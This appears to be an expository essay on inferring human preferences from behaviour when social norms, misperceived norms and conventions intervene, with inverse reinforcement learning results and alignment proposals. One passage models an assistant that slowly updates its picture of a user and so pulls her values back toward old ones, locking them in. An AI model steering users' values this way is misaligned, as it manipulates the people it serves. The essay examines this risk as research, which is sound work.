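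| Misperceived social norm | People think that others support the rule | That most people do support it | Private surveys, then a test of whether behavior changes when people learn the results |
| Moral norm | People comply whatever others do or expect | That the rule is right | Behavior stays the same when expectations change and penalties disappear, and people give moral reasons for it |

Behavior is a good guide to what people want when they share a habit, but can be a very poor one when they misperceive a norm. For example, few Saudi wives worked outside the home, although most husbands thought women should be allowed to. A private survey is the easiest way to distinguish a shared habit from a misperceived norm, because people with a shared habit should say that they want to do it and guess that others do too. A gap between people's opinions and their guesses about others is only a first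 clue, as the 60-country survey showed, so it also matters whether people change their behavior once they learn what others think.

Conventions are unusual because there may be no private preference behind them. A driver alone on the roads would hardly care which side she used. Even if she would like everyone to use a particular side, observing traffic won't reveal that preference.

A chance to opt out shows whether people find complying a burden. Drivers don't pay to avoid roads where people keep right, but some players in the dictator game gave up $1 to avoid dividing $10. Opting out doesn't show what kind of rule people are avoiding. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar may be avoiding a social norm of giving or her own moral conviction that she should give.

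### Adding expectations to the model

Ben returned his tray because of what he expected of the other diners, so one remedy is to include his expectations in the model. This works well if someone has measured them, but a learner that has only his choices must infer both his beliefs and his preferences from those choices.

Suppose the learner knows that Ben values the walk to the rack at −1 and returning the tray at 2.9 in total. Fitting in must then be worth 3.9 to him. If this value is a weight multiplied by the share of diners he expects to return their trays, he might have a weight of 3.9 and expect everyone to do it, or a weight of 7.8 and expect half of them to. A sign then tells him that half of diners return their trays. If his weight is 3.9, he will return his tray 72% of the time instead of 95%. If it is 7.8, he will still return it 95% of the time, because he already expected half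 of them to.

The problem gets worse as the model becomes more realistic. If a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, their choices provide only 10 independent probabilities. Their rewards, beliefs and patience amount to 211 unknowns by Rawat and Rust's formula, and most of these are beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual odds.

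Pluralistic ignorance violates that assumption. In the invented household from the Saudi case, a wife's job was worth 1 in itself, but its total value was −2.7 because her husband believed that 37% of other men disapproved. Suppose the real figure is 13%. A learner that knew how much disapproval mattered to him, but assumed that he knew the real figure, would conclude that the job itself was worth −1.4, which has the wrong sign.

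Choices can reveal beliefs if the preferences are already known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who could reasonably assume that servers want to win the game and so used the direction of the serves to infer what the servers believed about their chances. This method doesn't work for the Saudi husbands, because their preferences are what is in question.

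Another shortcut is to assume a value for one action, such as doing nothing, and measure the others against it. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too. The assumption is risky where there is a social norm, because doing nothing may break it. In the fundraiser example, giving $10 left a household $2 worse off than if nobody had visited, and refusing left it $3.75 worse off. A learner that set the value of refusing at zero would conclude that giving was worth $1.75 and might recommend more visits.

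### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

A learner also needs a rule for how people turn beliefs and preferences into choices, and it can't reliably learn that rule from the same data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that favoring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. For example, a diner who likes clear tables and always picks the best option behaves just like one who likes clutter and always picks the worst. Favoring simplicity does not rule out the second explanation, even though it is absurd.

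Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far a learner's inferred reward can be from the true reward when its model is slightly wrong. They measured this distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They asked whether the learner could guarantee that the distance would stay below a given limit. They proved the following for the softmax rule.

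- If people's behavior differs even slightly from what the rule predicts, the learner cannot guarantee any limit below 1.
- If the learner is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, it cannot guarantee any limit below 0.5.
- The same is true if it is slightly wrong about what people's actions lead to.

By contrast, a wrong noise level σ does no such harm. It stretches or shrinks all the inferred values but leaves their order unchanged.

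Errors about the consequences of actions matter especially for norms, because those consequences include other people's reactions. Suppose a learner assumes that a diner who leaves a tray gets a scowl 10% of the time. If the diner is indifferent to leaving it, his rewards could be 1,000 when nobody scowls and −9,000 when somebody does, since the weighted values, 900 and −900, cancel out. If the true chance is 11%, the same rewards average −100, so an error of one percentage point turns indifference into strong dislike.

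These are worst cases, so they don't show that a typical estimate is badly wrong. Few people care about scowls that much. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem, though the designer would have to be sure that the true one was not among them. They also recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining them with other kinds of data.

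### What recent methods can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people already know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In one example, someone tries several genres of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. How much an observer can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns.

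Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, which means that her average loss from not always choosing the best genre shrinks toward zero. An observer can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is the best. But the observer cannot tell how much she prefers thrillers to comedies, because a no-regret learner may stop watching comedies whether she hates them or likes them nearly as much as thrillers.

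Now suppose that she follows the softmax rule and that her estimates of how much she enjoys each genre become accurate over time. She will still watch an occasional comedy, and how often she does shows how much less she enjoys comedies than thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover how much she enjoys each genre, up to a constant, if it knows how noisy her choices are.

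In both versions, she has one fixed reward for each choice. A newcomer to a cafeteria is also learning, but she is partly learning how the other diners react. These methods could at best recover the total value of returning a tray there, not how much of it comes from the other diners.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer how much weight a person gives each of several values. They tested their method in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through Shanghai. Someone must first supply the list of values. If a driver avoided a street because of what the neighbors would think, and the list did not include the neighbors' opinions, the method would have to attribute the choice to a listed value.

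A learner may not always need to know the true reward. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. For example, we can predict that an American driver will keep right tomorrow without knowing what she thinks of driving on the left.

### The last apple in the bowl

Norms can make a person's choices look inconsistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts an example that the economist Amartya Sen made famous. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left, so she politely takes nothing. If the bowl had held a second apple, she would have taken the first.

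She therefore chooses nothing over the apple on one occasion and the apple over nothing on another. This violates the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that someone who chooses one option when a second is available should not choose the second when the first is available.

Suppose she takes the last apple in a bowl 10% of the time, but takes an apple from a bowl of two equally good ones 90% of the time. Under the softmax rule with σ set to 1, her choices from the first bowl imply that taking an apple is worth 2.2 less to her than taking nothing, and her choices from the second imply that it is worth 1.5 more. No single value for an apple fits both, but her choices are consistent if an apple is worth 1.5 and the rudeness of taking the last one subtracts 3.7.

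Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people like this guest can still be maximizing something if their preferences can depend on the process of choosing and on who is choosing. But the standard assumptions about regular choice then need significant changes. List's dictators showed a similar pattern with real money, becoming less likely to give once they could also take.

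The inconsistency disappears once we treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but the learner then needs a way to decide which differences matter. If it can relabel options freely, it can make any set of choices look consistent but can't predict the next one. Knowing the norm lets it choose the right label and work out where else that label applies. For example, it can predict that the guest will probably leave the last slice of cake too, but eat the last apple when she is alone at home.

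### A better model of the person

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who coauthored the study on people who are still learning, thinks machines should learn human preferences from behavior and aim to satisfy them. On this view, Ben's tray and the last apple are reasons to model people better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as the ultimate target, suggest doing this by treating habits and mistakes as the result of sensibly using limited time and attention, and by giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer.

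The model can include other people as well. An assistant that knew Ben disliked the walk but wanted to fit in could return his tray when he ate with others and leave it when he ate alone. This approach can also serve people who disagree with their community, such as a wife who wants a job in a place where few wives work.

The main objection is that norms may shape private preferences too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A woman who grew up where wives never worked may sincerely prefer to stay at home, even if she knows nobody would mind her taking a job. Changing what she expects of others would not undo the effect of her upbringing.

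A defender of this approach could say that the assistant should satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution for people who lack facts or have not thought enough. But if a person's values have changed because she adapted to an oppressive environment, her new values are no better informed than her old ones, so the assistant cannot decide which to serve from information alone.

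### Norms as a target or as limits

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate them. For example, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to harm others. The assistant still has to learn the user's preferences, but the standard determines how it uses them.

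They argue that much chatbot training already works this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not which answer they would personally enjoy.

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) looks to how human societies solve the same problem. According to *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her ICML talk, societies get people to behave well toward one another by deciding together which behavior is acceptable and holding people to it, not by giving everyone the same preferences. She therefore wants AI systems to understand a society's norms and adapt as those norms change, which she thinks a fixed document such as a constitution cannot achieve.

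The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a more modest case for norms as limits. Shah divides learning human values into learning what to do and learning what not to do, and expects ordinary AI research to make progress on what to do. Catastrophes come from failing to learn what not to do, which is mostly what norms cover. People also learn their society's norms but struggle to say what their values are. An AI system that stayed within human norms might therefore avoid disaster, even if nobody had worked out what humanity ultimately wants.

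But norms can be unjust. An assistant that followed every rule people enforce would have helped Saudi husbands keep their wives at home, even though no majority supported this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards for AI instead of having it copy existing ones, partly because they recognize that many norms are oppressive. Learning a norm also does not commit an assistant to obeying it, since the assistant needs to know the norm to help someone break it safely.

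Norms can also become outdated, and many assume ordinary human abilities. For example, people are generally allowed to say whatever others will find interesting. This works partly because no person is so interesting that listeners can't walk away, but a machine might be.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how AI assistants might slow down changes in values. In a simplified version of its equations, the values that best suit current conditions move by 1 unit a year, and a person closes 20% of the gap between her values and those each year. She eventually trails by 5 units.

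Suppose she now has an assistant that moves her values 20% of the way toward its picture of them each year. If it updates only 10% of that picture a year, she will trail by 15 units, because the assistant keeps pulling her back toward her earlier values. If it updates the whole picture every year, she will trail by 6 units. Because this influence is built into the model as an assumption, the result shows how values could become locked in, but not how likely that is. An assistant that learned its users' preferences could cause the same problem as one that learned their norms.

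Frequent updating would help with outdated norms but not with unjust ones. Negotiation may not help with unjust norms either. Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position* that if the negotiators hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values.

### Ideals that people would endorse

Some researchers would align AI with what people would approve of on reflection. The best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, is based on what humanity as a whole would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to turn such an abstract principle into a working system.

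Kazeev and Phan propose that AI should be competent at solving the user's problem, but always accurate, honest and lawful. It could adapt to local values and customs only within those limits. For example, an assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

Someone must choose these ideals, and people can dispute the choice. Kazeev and Phan say that the limits reflect what people want from AI when they think about it, and that developers can check them against something other than users' approval, such as the accuracy of forecasts. But a forecasting score cannot show that honesty matters more than kindness. Lawfulness is even harder to defend as a neutral standard. Kazeev and Phan use the word to mean predictable and uniform enforcement, and they acknowledge that not every law is just. For example, a state could uniformly enforce a law against women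 working.

The three positions overlap, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant learns preferences and Kazeev and Phan's follows many local customs. They differ most clearly when preferences, norms and ideals conflict. Suppose a user wants a building permit in a town where everyone pays officials a bribe and nobody minds. Both his preferences and the local norm favor paying, but Kazeev and Phan's assistant would refuse to help. In the Saudi case, most husbands privately disagreed with the norm, and an assistant could have helped simply by telling them that most other husbands did too.

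### Valuing a convention for itself

All of this assumes that we can separate what people want from the norms and conventions they follow to get it, but people may come to value a convention for itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who follow a norm because it is convenient from people who have come to care about it, such as a feminist who wants to uphold a norm of equality. If this happens often, a learner that treats conventions as mere coordination will miss some of what people value.

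The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that nearly everyone internalizes their society's norms. In his theory, children absorb these norms so thoroughly that they later want to comply and feel guilty if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws out a testable prediction: once people have internalized a norm, their expectations about whether others will conform should no longer affect what they do.

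Often they still do, as the experiments with dictators and red lights showed. The encyclopedia adds that people quickly learn new norms when they marry or change jobs, and that beliefs about honesty, which people typically acquire in childhood, often don't predict honest behavior. Parsons's theory may therefore describe some people's moral norms, but not norms in general.

Bicchieri offers a less demanding account of internalization. People learn a norm in a small group where breaking it has consequences, then follow it by default in new situations until the disadvantages clearly outweigh the benefits. Having a default saves them the effort of working out what to do each time, but it also means that a short test can mislead a value learner. A diner who still returns her tray after a week in the untidy cafeteria may have an unconditional preference for doing so, or she may not yet have reconsidered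 her default.

Even a long test can miss some of what people value. A woman might come to love her village's own language, which probably survived because everybody there understood it. She would still switch to the national language if all her neighbors did, because she wants them to understand her. The usual test would classify her preference for the village language as conditional, and a learner would wrongly conclude that the two languages serve her equally well.

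She wants the whole village to keep speaking it. In terms of the driving example, the payoff when everyone follows the current convention is now higher than the payoff when everyone follows the other one. Her choice of words can't show this, because she always speaks as her neighbors do. A learner would have to ask her whether she would rather live in a village that speaks as hers does or in one that speaks differently.
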